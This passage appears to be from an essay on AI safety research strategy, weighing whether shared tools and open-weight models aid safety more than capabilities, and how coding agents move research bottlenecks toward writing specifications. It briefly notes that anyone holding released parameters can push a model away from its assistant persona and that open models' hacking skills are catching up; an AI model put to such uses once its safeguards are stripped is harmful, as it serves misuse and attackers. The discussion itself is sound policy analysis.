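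Sharing tools may not help if they speed up capabilities work as much as safety work. Suppose AI will become dangerous in five years and the necessary safety work will take six. A tool that doubles the speed of both kinds of work shortens these times to two and a half years and three years, so the safety work still comes too late. If the tool doubles the speed of safety work but speeds up capabilities work by only 10%, the safety work will be done in three years, about a year and a half before AI becomes dangerous.

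One reply is that alignment researchers mostly use models and tools that would exist without them. Alibaba would have released Qwen and mathematicians would have built mathlib anyway, so using either adds little to capabilities. This argument is weaker for new tools and grants of computing power that would not exist without alignment research.

Another argument is that shared resources help universities a lot but leading companies only a little, because those companies already have better models and more computers. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. The gap is also shrinking in at least one area, hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six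 to ten months through most of 2025. Companies just behind the leaders can also gain from open models.

Researchers could also choose resources that favour safety. Thinking Machines suggests training a model on defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, and then measuring how much it improves at both defence and attack. If defence improved much more, developers would have a way to favour defenders. Nobody knows yet whether the difference would persist if an attacker trained the model further. Thinking Machines has an interest in the answer because it releases open-weight models.

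Releasing a model's parameters also allows misuse. Anyone with the parameters can push the model away from its assistant persona as easily as towards it, and a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The company behind a closed model could use the same discovery only for defence.

The objection is therefore strongest against releasing the most capable models and giving out computing power without conditions. It is weaker against a tool such as Petri, which mainly finds faults, though fixing those faults also makes a model easier to sell.

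### When AI agents write the code

AI agents can now do much of the programming that research requires, so tools may soon be less scarce. For example, a researcher who needs a program to record activations in an unusual model can increasingly ask an agent to write it. Clark describes 82 tasks that a research intern might do, such as checking a paper's figures against its data or recognising that a series of experiments has reached a dead end. The best agent scored 68.3% using Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

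Agents are even more productive where a computer can check the result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun their own formalization project in 2024 and expected it to take years. But everyone already agreed on the statement to prove, which fits on one line.

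When people have to write the statement themselves, it now takes more of their time than the proof does. The cryptography company Succinct had Claude turn a research paper into Lean. Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the definitions and theorem statements were the main human bottleneck, because somebody had to compare every line with the paper's meaning. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also say that the difficulty has moved from proving to specifying. They work for a firm that sells help with specifications, but Succinct's experience supports their claim.

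Few problems in alignment research are stated as clearly as Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent can run a thousand tests of honesty overnight, but a person has to decide what counts as a lie and whether the tests resemble real use. If the tests are poor, the agent will just produce misleading results faster. Good questions are therefore likely to become scarcer relative to tools, at least until agents get better at asking them. Computing power will probably stay scarce too, since researchers who can write experiments in an hour will want to run more of them.
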